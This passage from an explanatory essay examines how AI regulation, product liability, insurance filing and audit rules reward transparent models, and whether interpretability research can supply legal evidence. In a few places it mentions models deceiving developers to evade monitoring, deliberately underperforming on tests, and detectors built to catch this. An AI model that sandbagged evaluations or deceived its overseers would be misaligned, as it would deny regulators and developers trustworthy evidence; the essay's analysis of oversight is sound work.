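The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label. The comparison also fits the incentive, since a label lets buyers compare ingredients and may embarrass a company into improving them, but doesn't require the company to know how the body digests the product. Similarly, a developer can fill in all 31 items for a neural network about as easily as for a short list of rules.

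The rule may not last. In December 2025 the federal health-technology office, ONC, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* lists among ONC's reasons a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal came about a year after the duty began, which left little time to find out whether hospitals were choosing better tools. It does not appear to have become final, so the duty still stands. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* indicates that the change would apply as soon as a final rule took effect.

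### Why a simple insurance model is easier to file

Many US states require insurers to file their method of setting car and home premiums. Some approve the method before the insurer can use it, while others review the rates after the insurer has started using it. In either case, the regulator has to check that rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

The industry's standard tool is the generalised linear model, or GLM. In its usual form for pricing, it starts with a base cost and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic:

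$$\text{expected cost}=e^{\beta_0}\times e^{\beta_1x_1}\times\dots\times e^{\beta_nx_n}$$

If the base is $500 and the factors are 1.6 for drivers under 25 and 1.25 for drivers with an earlier claim, a young driver with a claim has an expected cost of 500 × 1.6 × 1.25, or $1,000. A positive β means a surcharge and a negative β means a discount. In *Random Forest Models*, a presentation to state regulators, Kloese (2021) points out that an insurer can put the factors in lookup tables, which let a regulator easily check predictions for many customers. GLMs also come with standard statistical tests that help the regulator find doubtful factors.

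Tree ensembles are much harder to check. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the driver has an earlier claim, to reach a prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. In Kloese's example, a 22-year-old has no earlier claims and drives a five-year-old car worth $15,000. One tree predicts $10 and another predicts $15, so the model predicts $12.50.

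Anyone can follow that calculation, but a real forest may have a thousand trees. With up to five yes-or-no questions on each path through a tree, the forest can have 32,000 endpoints. Even if an insurer disclosed all of them, a regulator could reproduce any single price and still have little idea how the model treats young drivers in general. Kloese warns that a full audit would probably require a lot of programming.

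The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, lists what regulators can ask for about tree-based models in *Appendix B-Trees* (2022). An insurer may have to justify the number of trees and their depth, and the NAIC considers eight or more levels "extremely high". If a smaller forest is about as accurate as a larger one, the NAIC prefers the smaller one. Insurers should also supply five to ten worked examples and a plot of how each input relates to the prediction, with a rational explanation of the relationship. They don't have to prove causation, but a regulator may look harder at a relationship that nobody can explain.

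This imposes a moderate burden but does not ban opaque models. The NAIC estimated that insurers would already have documents covering more than half of the items and would need deeper analysis for about a quarter. In its *Predictive Modeling Checklist*, Arizona's insurance department (DIFI) requests filings on random forests and other tree models as well as GLMs.

Delays in review may cost an insurer more than the paperwork. The NAIC has a team that reviews models for states on request. A draft NAIC manual (2025) would normally limit each state to two new models a month and reserve two more slots per model for the insurer's answers to objections. The draft's checklist of required information covered only generalized linear models (GLMs), with checklists for other models to follow, so an insurer filing a GLM had a better idea of what the reviewers would want.

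### What insurers use where nobody reviews it first

If filing discourages opaque models, insurers should use more of them for tasks that regulators don't review in advance. The best available figures come from NAIC surveys summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026). The table shows the share of insurers that were using, planning or exploring AI for each task.

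| Task | Car insurers (2021) | Home insurers (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80% | 60% |
| Detecting fraud | 58% | 55% |
| Marketing | 53% | 53% |
| Setting rates | 40% | 46% |
| Deciding whom to insure | 31% | 62% |
| Preventing losses | 8% | 18% |

The first four rows fit the theory, since both home and car insurers reported less AI in setting rates than in claims, fraud detection and marketing. But the gaps are modest for home insurers, and almost no car insurers used AI to prevent losses, a task that hardly needs a rate filing. Claims may also suit AI better because they involve photographs and text. The surveys count planned systems together with working ones, and they don't show what kind of model insurers filed. The corresponding surveys of life and health insurers can't resolve the question because they counted GLMs as machine learning.

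Home insurers that didn't use AI often said they were waiting for guidance from regulators. Insurers in general cited a lack of business need, too little expertise or old computer systems. Old systems are a serious alternative to the filing theory as an explanation for why insurers use simple models. Lee and Antonio (2015) explained that most insurers' pricing systems could read only a limited number of tables, whereas a more complex model might need thousands. An insurer with such a system would have to use a simple model even if no regulator reviewed it.

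Europe offers a rough comparison, because EU law generally forbids member states from requiring insurers to get premium rates approved in advance. GLMs are still widespread there, even though black-box models often predict better, according to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025). The paper links their continued use partly to data-protection duties. Advance approval therefore can't fully explain why insurers use simple pricing models.

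Insurers can also use an opaque model without charging customers the prices it produces. Akur8's *The Actuarial Angle* reports that many insurers use gradient-boosted trees, another kind of tree ensemble, to explore their data or for part of the pricing process, but have not replaced GLMs with them. Akur8 sells transparent pricing models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. *When stakes are high* (2022), by Roel Henckaerts, Katrien Antonio and Marie-Pier Côté, describes one way to combine the two kinds of model. It uses a complex model to find how claims vary with each characteristic, groups similar values together and fits a GLM to the groups.

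This avoids Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, because the GLM itself sets the price. The customer may pay a slightly less accurate price, but the regulator can check how the insurer calculated it.

It is hard to find out how common this is. The NAIC keeps its reports on filed models confidential, so outsiders can't use them to count filings by type. According to NOLHGA (2026), an association of life and health insurance guaranty funds, regulators were still drafting a questionnaire in January 2026 that would require insurers to report how many AI models directly affect consumers. The answers would not separate filed models from those that actuaries only used to help build a filed model.

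### When a product is too complicated for the victim to investigate

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes opacity expensive in court after someone is hurt, whereas insurance regulators can ask questions beforehand. The Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not for discrimination or financial loss alone, so it wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan.

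A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Someone injured by a trained model will rarely have the records needed to prove any of that. Under Article 9, if they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in an easily understandable form, if the effort would be proportionate. According to a recital, the company may have to create new documents by compiling evidence it already has, but this does not seem to require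 it to research how its model works.

Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it because of technical or scientific complexity. The company then has to rebut the presumption. One of the directive's examples of such difficulty is having to explain the "inner workings of an AI system".

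### An overdose with two explanations

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses a phone app that recommends insulin doses. It recommends nine units for a light meal, for which she usually needs about one. She takes the nine units, her blood sugar drops dangerously low, and she ends up in hospital. She can't rule out that she typed something wrong.

A court orders the developer to hand over the app's logs and test results. Her expert still can't explain why the neural network chose nine, so the court finds that she faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect. Since the dose was so unusual, the court also finds a defect likely and presumes one. The developer now has to show that the app was safe, or that something else caused the overdose.

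It might find that she had eaten 9 grams of carbohydrate but entered 90. Rerun with the correct figure, the model might recommend one unit, and further tests might confirm that it adjusts doses properly to meal size. These results would do much to rebut the presumption, though she could still argue that a safe app should have questioned such an unusual entry.

Or the developer might find that the entry was correct but the glucose sensor had lost its connection, and that the network had learned in training to treat a missing reading as a very high one. The developer could then fully explain the overdose, but the explanation would prove her case and might also prove the case of every other user whose sensor disconnected.

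Neither finding necessarily requires mechanistic interpretability, because the developer could reach both by changing the recorded inputs and rerunning the model. Evidence from inside the network would help more if her expert suspected a flaw that appeared only under untested conditions, since a developer can't rule that out by repeating its existing tests.

If the app used a short dosing formula, her expert could follow the calculation. The court might then see no excessive difficulty and leave her to prove the defect herself. That helps a developer whose formula is sound, but if the formula also mishandled missing readings, her expert could point to the faulty line. The presumption therefore gives developers the strongest reason to choose transparent models when they are fairly confident that their products are safe.

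Under the directive, a company can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence does not protect a company that failed to investigate if that knowledge would have allowed the defect to be found. If the company did investigate, a court may order it to disclose the results as evidence.

Courts have not yet applied the new presumptions, so there is no record of how much they add to the cost of an opaque model. Claimants will have to sue under national law, which member states must update by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of its new act in September 2025. If a country misses that deadline, someone injured there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although judges must read existing law in line with it as far as they can. The directive leaves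 countries little room to change the main rules, but for some kinds of product they may remove the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, which would make an untested model riskier to sell there.

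## What do documentation and audit rules make developers write down?

A court can order a developer to hand over records about a model only if the developer kept some. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed record-keeping rules for trained models. It has one list of what the records must contain for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

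The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file on a high-risk system to show that the system complies with the Act and to let authorities check this. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation for authorities and for companies that build products on their models. The table sorts the contents of Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, which covers general-purpose models.

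| What the developer must write down | Where | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, distribution, instructions or usage policy | Both | Surface description |
| Development steps, training methods, design choices and reasons for them | Both | Recipe |
| Architecture and computing resources | Both | Recipe |
| Origin, selection and cleaning of the data | Both | Recipe |
| "General logic" of the system and its algorithms | Annex IV | Recipe, possibly mechanism |
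| "Relevance of the different parameters" | Both | Unclear |
| Accuracy, including for specific groups, with test logs and signed reports | Annex IV | Surface description |
| Evaluation results and adversarial testing | Annex XI, most advanced models only | Surface description |
| Fine-tuning and other adaptations | Annex XI, most advanced models only | Recipe |
| Human oversight, and help with interpreting outputs | Annex IV | Surface description, possibly reasons for single decisions |
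| Changes to the system, planned or already made | Annex IV | Recipe |
| Energy consumption | Annex XI | Surface description |
| Cybersecurity, risk management, monitoring after sale, standards followed | Annex IV | Company procedures |

Only two of these phrases could cover a model's mechanism, and neither annex defines them. For a credit scorecard, the general logic is the table of points, so a developer who describes it properly has disclosed the mechanism. The developer of a neural network could write that the system learned from past loans to estimate an applicant's risk of default from 30 inputs. That description is arguably the network's general logic, but it reveals almost nothing about the computation. Patent law has a similar imbalance, though developers lose less by disclosing here because regulators must keep the file confidential.

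"Parameters" could mean the numbers a model learns, but nobody could explain the relevance of each one in a network with billions of them. In some other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act's rules on recommender systems, the word means the criteria that determine what people see. If Annex IV uses it the same way, a developer of a high-risk system might comply by ranking the inputs by their SHAP values.

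### A short form for very large models

The evidence of what the phrase means is better for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form that developers can fill in to meet their documentation duties. The code is voluntary. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused.

The form recommends 20 words on the model's architecture, and "a transformer architecture" would be enough. It recommends 100 words on the main design specifications, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main training choices. A developer can therefore use about 720 words to describe how it built a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The form also recommends up to 500 words on the model's intended uses and the kinds of product that could include it.

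The training item covers "the relevance of different parameters". In the form's sample answer, a model starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word, and then trains on human preferences. The answer includes the training algorithm and the loss function, but no explanation of what any learned parameter does. The drafters apparently took this item to be about the training method, although a court could read the Act differently.

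The makers of the adding network could have completed this form before they discovered that the network was doing trigonometry.

Few people will read the completed forms. Regulators receive an item from the form only if they request it and strictly need it for their work. Companies that build on the model receive the description of its architecture but not the description of its training. The European Commission only encourages developers to consider publishing the information.

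### Where the EU code mentions a model's internals

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, another part of the code, covers models advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health or security. It was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models. Before selling one, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risks and identifies foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must also include the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.

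The chapter refers to a model's internals in several places, though it doesn't seem to use the word "interpretability". Its list of sources of risk includes a lack of explainability. It also requires a root-cause analysis after a serious incident, but a company can provide one by describing the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed. A passage on valid evaluations mentions a model's "inner workings", but its example is reasoning traces. These are the text that some models write before they answer, and they don't necessarily match what the model computed.

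The access rules go further and require the company to give its evaluation teams, and any outside evaluators it uses, adequate access to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", access to activations (the intermediate values a network computes) and gradients (how much its output would change if those values or the parameters changed slightly). Most interpretability methods need this kind of access, as Orgad and colleagues pointed out. An evaluator could therefore use it to study the model's mechanism, but the code doesn't require anyone to do so.

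That could change without any new wording. Companies that sign the code agree to use evaluation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. The methods the chapter lists today, such as benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations, mostly test behaviour. If examining activations became the best way to detect deliberate underperformance, the AI Office could argue that the code already required it. The Commission can also amend Annex IV if technical progress means regulators need more information to assess compliance.

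### California and New York

Two US states require developers to publish information about their most powerful models. California's SB 53 (2025) took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the company's website and a way to contact it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also publish a framework describing how they assess risks, decide whether to release a model, protect its weights and respond to incidents.

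All of this is superficial description or company procedure. SB 53 doesn't require even the EU's 20 words on architecture, or anything about training data. A separate California law, AB 2013, does make developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training datasets. However, anyone can read what the developer publishes under SB 53, except for parts redacted to protect, for example, trade secrets or security.

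SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to find out what inside the model produced the deception.

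New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* repeats most of the Californian wording, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it.

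The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, redacted documents properly and made accurate public statements. Developers could not make payment depend on the result, and from 2029 they would have to choose a verifier accredited by the state.

Even without the bill, the RAISE Act will, once in effect, let the state seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because the state could penalize a company for not examining its models' internals only if the company had committed to doing so.

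### What accountants have to write down

Auditors work under a more demanding standard. After Arthur Andersen destroyed documents about its client Enron, the collapsing energy company, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an auditor's file must enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to tell who did the work and who reviewed it. The PCAOB based its proposal for this test on a standard for government audits.

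Other parts of the standard make it harder for auditors to revise their account afterwards. An auditor who samples invoices must record how they were chosen, for example by taking every 40th invoice starting at number 452. The file must include significant evidence that contradicts the auditor's final conclusion, and any disagreements within the team about important matters. The auditor has 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the file, can then add documents but not remove them, and must keep the file for seven years. If the records don't show that someone did the work, a spoken explanation alone isn't enough.

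The test covers the auditor's work. A newcomer should be able to see how the auditor confirmed that a warehouse contained $10 million of stock, but the test doesn't require an explanation of why the stock isn't selling.

### An equivalent for trained models

The closest equivalent would be a file that let an experienced engineer, new to the project, understand how the developer trained and tested a model and who approved its release. The developer would have to keep unfavourable results. If it ran a safety test with four differently worded sets of questions and the model failed on one, it could not discard that result and keep the other three. Annex IV already comes close by requiring test logs and "all test reports", signed and dated, whereas SB 53 requires only summaries.

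This would be a real improvement in the evidence about a model's behaviour, but it would not require mechanistic understanding.

A more ambitious rule would require the file to explain to an experienced researcher how the model computes its answers. For the adding network, the file would contain the cosine formula, the experiments in which researchers removed frequencies, and a note that the formula leaves about 5% of the variation in the output scores unexplained. The researcher could repeat the experiments. Nobody could write such a file for a whole large language model today, so the rule would effectively ban these models. SR 11-7, the former US bank guidance, used similar language about understanding how a model works, but banks could satisfy it with much less.

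A regulator could take a workable middle course and require evidence for each claim that a developer relies on when it argues that a model is safe. Accountants organise their files in a similar way, around assertions such as the claim that the stock exists. A developer might claim, for instance, that its model wasn't deliberately underperforming on tests, because a detector trained on the model's activations found no sign of it. The file would have to show how the developer built the detector, how often it missed known cases, and which results counted against the claim.

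A developer could avoid this work by making no claims about its model's internals. Accounting rules deal with the same problem by specifying some of the assertions in advance, so a company can't decline to state whether its inventory exists. An AI regulator would also have to specify some claims, and would first need to know which claims about internals anyone can test.

### What developers disclose in practice

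The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models. Alexander Wan and colleagues published the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December 2025. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people used the models after release.

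Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues added questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But scores also fell for companies that were in both editions, with Meta going from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. These scores come from before SB 53 took effect, so they don't show how companies responded to it.

The questions are mostly about how a model is built, how it behaves and how it is used, so a company could score very well without knowing how its model works internally. The low average score suggests that many developers don't publish even the information they already have.

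New York City has a narrower rule. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. To calculate the ratios, the auditor needs only the tool's outputs and the applicants' demographic data.

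In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether an employer with no published audit had no such tool, had decided that its tool was exempt, or was ignoring the law.

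In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### When published results changed a model

Examples of developers changing a model because they had to document it are hard to find. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues added detailed descriptions to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Weekly downloads then tended to rise. Users apparently valued the descriptions, but the models themselves stayed the same.

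Audits by outsiders have had a clearer effect. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates for darker-skinned women were as high as 34.7%. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for that group had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

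Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates in the same way, so the two companies are an imperfect comparison group. But the publicity probably caused much of the improvement, because all three named companies fixed the specific weakness the audit had exposed. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data. It made these changes in response to evidence about the model's behaviour and didn't need to explain what the original model had been computing.

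The New York City audits could in principle have the same effect, but employers commission them and can decide that the law doesn't apply. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the products themselves and published the results under the companies' names.

### Outside auditors by agreement

In late September 2026, six US companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was also considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

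*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding.

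The auditors are therefore due to start before the control standards are ready. An audit of controls usually checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. The published goals don't appear to include any evidence from inside a model. Whether auditors look for such evidence will depend on the January standards and on the access each company grants.

Congress is considering three broader proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None appears to require developers to explain how their models compute answers, but the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to examine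 a model's activations.

### What the records are good for

Even a surface description can be useful years later, because it records what a developer knew and claimed on a particular date. For example, Annex IV would require the developer of the insulin app that treated a missing sensor reading as a very high one to keep signed test reports. If the reports showed that the app had failed with a disconnected sensor, the injured woman would have strong evidence of a defect. The developer would find it hard to argue that the fault had been impossible to discover if the reports showed that nobody had tested for it.

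SB 53 and the RAISE Act also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A state lawyer can compare a company's published claims with its internal test results. Developers who redact a document must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist.

This is a good argument for documentation rules, but records contain only what somebody looked into. If no one has studied how a model works internally, later investigators will have to do so, perhaps with better methods, and they will need the model itself.

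None of the lists above requires developers to keep the model's parameters. The EU code requires signatories to keep documentation on the most advanced models for at least ten years after release, but to protect the parameters only until they have published or "securely deleted" them. A developer could delete a retired model, keep the paperwork, and still comply. Requiring developers to store a copy would cost them very little compared with training, and it would let researchers examine the model after an incident even if nobody had understood it at release.

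## Could interpretability research supply the evidence a law would need?

A stored copy of a model helps investigators only if they can work out what it computes. Likewise, a law that rewards mechanistic understanding can work only if developers can explain how a model works and someone else can check the explanation. Researchers can now do both for narrow behaviours in small models. For the most powerful models, they can produce partial explanations, but outsiders have no settled way to check them.

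### Features, circuits and interventions

To reverse-engineer a network, researchers first have to decide how to divide it into parts. The obvious parts are its neurons, the individual units whose values it computes, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activity of many neurons as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features each seem to stand for one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

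A list of features doesn't show how the network uses them. Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, tries to show this for one answer at a time. As *WASD* (2026) explains, researchers first build a replacement model, which imitates the original but computes with features. They then draw a graph that runs from the words of the prompt, through the active features, to the answer. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), each link has the weight

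$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *aₛ* is how active the source feature is and *w* is its effect on the target per unit of activity.

In Anthropic's best-known example, from 2025, its model Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Interventions like this are the field's strongest evidence because they test a prediction about what the model will do.

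### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a model's circuits easier to find by forcing most of its weights to be zero during training, so that each part connects to only a few others. The model learned to write Python code, in which quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with.

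The circuit that does this is small enough to describe in full. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

To isolate such circuits, the researchers deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss, a measure of error, at a target of 0.15, as VentureBeat reports. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of

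$$e^{-0.15}\approx 0.86$$

or 86%. The researchers could have raised that figure by keeping more connections. When they instead deleted the circuit and kept everything else, the model did the task very badly. Averaged over all their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

A developer could defend this account in court, but it covers only one behavior of a very small model. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), extends the approach to single weights. It reports that researchers could individually explain a substantial fraction of the weights left in a sparse model, far more than in an ordinary model.

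### Is the account faithful and complete?

A legal standard would need at least four tests for an explanation of a model. The explanation should match what the model computes, cover enough of that computation to support the developer's claim, hold up when another team repeats the work, and cost no more than developers and regulators can afford.

Researchers usually check the match by disabling everything outside the circuit. *MechRL* (2026) describes how this works on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. The researchers run the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour and on an altered prompt that doesn't. They repeat the first run, but overwrite every connection outside the circuit with its value from the altered prompt's run. If the model's prediction barely changes, the circuit is faithful on that prompt.

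A circuit found using one set of prompts may not be faithful on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". On a faithfulness score where higher is better, one circuit found using sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on versions with filler and −0.62 on versions with three people. An auditor who reran only the developer's own prompts would miss these lower scores.

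Another weakness of circuit tracing is that the graph describes the replacement model, not the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, warns that an internally consistent graph can still mispredict the original model's behavior, and tests its graphs by switching off features in that model. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that automates a further step, translating the graph into ordinary language. Its explanations of circuits passed every check on the test prompts, but those checks compare the text with the graph, so passing them doesn't prove that the graph is right. Separate interventions gave better evidence, since changing the traced features affected the model's output much more than changing random ones.

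Some claims require a more complete account of the model than others. One well-tested circuit could show that a lender's model uses postcodes. An auditor trying to show that a chatbot has no mechanism for deceiving people would have to rule out every place where one might be. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

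*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which a search for a concept inside a model can fail. A feature that seems to represent the concept may stay inactive in some cases where the concept is present. Networks can also contain spare pathways that take over when researchers disable the main one. The absence of any activation in a "deception" feature during testing is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

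Orgad and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models". They add that many studies of language models examine a single next word, while real systems write long answers. Even with full access to a leading model, a regulator would lack a reliable way to confirm a developer's claim that it has no such mechanisms.

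### Would another team find the same thing?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. On one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Two auditors who followed the same instructions but used different seeds could therefore report mostly different features.

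The instability of some features is less damaging than it sounds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across training runs carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. A regulator could reasonably tell developers to rely only on features that recur over several runs. It should also ask for a control, because Lan and colleagues cite evidence that automated labelling finds plausible features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

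Careful researchers can also disagree about a mechanism. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies of small networks that learned operations such as combining two shuffles into one. These networks were closely related to the adding network, which is among the simplest the field studies, yet the two studies reached contradictory conclusions about how they worked. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. A judge who heard the first two teams as expert witnesses would have had little basis for choosing between them.

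There is less evidence on cost. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports that existing ways of extracting circuits need substantial extra computation and skilled researchers to interpret the results. Nobody seems to have published a price for auditing a leading model in this way. Orgad and colleagues suggest comparing the cost with that of blunter measures, such as pausing a product's release. Even an expensive audit could look cheap by that comparison. But developers also have cheaper ways to correct a model. On a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, rewording the prompt or retraining the model often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

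### How an audit might catch a mistake

In a June 2026 paper, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors, and software would track which evidence each claim depends on.

They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study's researchers claim that certain components do the reasoning. The researchers replaced the key symptoms in each description so that the model stopped flagging the case, then restored one component at a time to its original state to see which ones brought the warning back.

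The auditors obtain the exact model, code and random seeds. They confirm that the altered descriptions still read naturally and change the model's answer, and they reproduce the main results on new cases. But they then find a problem with the study, which measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent."

Suppose that, before the researchers restore a component, the model gives "urgent" 20%, "non-urgent" 20% and all other words 60%. Afterwards it gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the model still doesn't prefer it to "non-urgent". The auditors therefore use the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers:

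$$\Delta\ell = z(\text{urgent})-z(\text{non-urgent})=\ln\frac{P(\text{urgent})}{P(\text{non-urgent})}$$

In this case the difference is zero both before and after. In the invented study, several components that had looked important have almost no effect, or a negative one, by this measure. The auditors reject the claim and ask the researchers to repeat the work with a measure registered in advance.

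An inspector who checked only that the study was reproducible would have approved it. But the proposal is far from being a legal standard. Lan and colleagues offer their guidelines as examples, say that nobody should trust an audit system until it has been tested in practice, and acknowledge that testing the largest models exhaustively may take too much computing power.

### What it costs to use only permitted concepts

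Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by building language models that are easier to interpret. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, measured the loss in performance for a model that reads descriptions of car accidents and decides whether the insured driver is liable, partly liable or not liable. They started from BERT, a language model that sorts text into categories rather than generating it.

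An insurance expert chose eight concepts that may legitimately affect the decision, such as whether each driver took defensive action. People then labelled example sentences for each concept, and the model averaged its internal representations of those sentences into a "prototype". To judge a new accident, the model finds the sentence most similar to each prototype and takes a weighted sum of the eight similarity scores. The expert fixed the sign of each weight, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault can only push the decision toward "liable", much as a monotonic constraint works in a credit model.

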